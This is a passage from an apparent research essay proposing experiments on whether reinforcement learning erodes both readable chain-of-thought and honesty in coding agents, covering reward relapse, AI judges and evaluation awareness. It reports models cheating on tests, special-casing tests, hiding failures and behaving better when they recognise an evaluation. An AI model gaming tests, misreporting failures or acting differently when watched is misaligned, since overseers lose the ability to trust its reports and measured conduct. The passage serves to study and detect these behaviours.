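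Finally, the team should remove the language reward and measure how quickly language and candour relapse. When Beigi and colleagues switched their model to a reward based on complete tests, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%. They restored the faulty reward after 80 steps, and cheating climbed back to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The better reward had suppressed the cheating without removing what the model had learned about how to cheat. A quick relapse in both language and candour would likewise mean that the language reward had suppressed the damage without repairing it.

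### Proposal 5: change only what honesty earns

This experiment changes only the reward for admitting a failure and keeps the model, tasks and prompts the same. The reward might be -0.1, -0.05, 0, 0.05 or 0.1 points, with four runs at each level, for a total of 20. In real work, an admission might benefit the agent because a colleague responds with help, but setting the reward directly lets the team control the exact amount.

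The team would then plot the change in the log-odds of admission against the payoff and fit a line. The slope measures contrary pressure, which is how strongly the habit responds to reward. The height of the line at zero payoff shows how much the habit changes when the reward does not depend on it. The team would repeat the experiment with ordinary wording in the chain of thought, using the same five payoffs.

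If the lack of reward erodes both habits, both lines should lie below zero at zero payoff, and a small positive payoff should preserve each habit. If only the line for wording lies below zero there, readable language decays when it isn't rewarded, but honesty decays only when it lowers reward. Byrnes's explanations of the two losses suggest roughly the second pattern.

Two lines with similar slopes would not show a shared cause, because reinforcement learning changes almost any habit that affects the reward. The height of each line at zero is more informative. Bottman and Oblomkov did not establish it in their bluffing experiments, which focused on the payoff at which honesty collapses.

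### Judges that confuse bad prose with bad conduct

All five experiments need separate measures of readability and conduct, and an AI judge can confuse the two. Golechha and colleagues found that one of the judges from Anthropic's study treated garbled reasoning as "strategic reasoning" and marked it as misconduct. In an experiment on a shared cause, this error would create the correlation the team was looking for, because the judge would report worse conduct as the language got worse.

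The UK team replaced the judges with a single stricter one, which counted gibberish and confusion as aligned. That removes the false alarms but can miss real breaches hidden in garbled messages. A better method would count unintelligible messages separately and judge conduct from actions where possible. For example, the files that an agent changed will show whether it special-cased a test, even if its messages are unintelligible.

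Readability can be measured with a comprehension test instead of a judge's rating. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examines how well weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. Sullivan and Koller based their own test partly on this work, asking small models to guess an answer from fragments of reasoning. Such a test does not depend on anyone's taste in prose, but it can miss changes in a word's meaning, as with o3's "watchers", so people should still read a sample closely.

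### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises that someone is testing its conduct. According to OpenAI, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during capability training, which included no alignment tasks. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests.

Golechha and colleagues tested 24 opening lines for the instructions given to a misaligned Olmo model. Lines that told the model it was being evaluated reduced misconduct more than lines that told it to behave ethically. In a model that had not learned to cheat, the same lines slightly increased misconduct. The team is not confident in these effects, which were small and came from only two models.

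If a model gets better at recognising evaluations during training, its measured conduct can stay level while its conduct in ordinary work gets worse. Researchers also detect this recognition mainly by reading the chain of thought, which becomes harder if the language drifts. The coding agent's honesty is therefore best measured in tasks that look like its everyday work. The team could repeat some of these tasks with a notice that they are evaluations, and the difference in results would show how much the agent's honesty depends on such cues.

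OpenAI used a more specific pair of tests, telling o3 in one version that a high score would block its deployment and in the other that a low score would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the version where a high score would block deployment. Researchers could similarly tell the coding agent in one version that its employer will discard work with reported failures, and in the other that its employer will discard work with unreported failures. An agent that reports its failures only in the second version has learned to follow the incentive.

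### Drift for each unit of reward

Comparing models at the end of training can also mislead, because a model that has learned little will usually have changed little. In 2023, *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* argued that the usual test scores were insufficient and that researchers should measure the trade-off between reward and drift. Researchers can do this by plotting reward against drift for every checkpoint and comparing training methods at the same level of reward.

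Suppose one training method raises the coding agent's success rate by 20 points and lowers its rate of admissions by 10. Another raises success by 5 points and lowers admissions by 5. The second agent ends up admitting more, but it lost one point of admissions for each point of success, twice the first agent's loss. A team should plot both readability and conduct against success rate. If their declines share a cause, a change in the training method that reduces the loss of one at a given success rate should usually reduce the loss of the other.

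The paper's own method, Elastic Reset, could improve both readability and honesty even if they had declined for separate reasons. During training, it periodically replaces the model with a running average of its recent weights, then resets that average to the initial model. This gave higher reward with less drift on a translation benchmark, a sentiment task and a technical chatbot. But it also pulls every habit back towards the initial model, whatever had changed it. A remedy that acts only on readability or only on honesty, such as a language reward, is therefore a better test of a shared cause.
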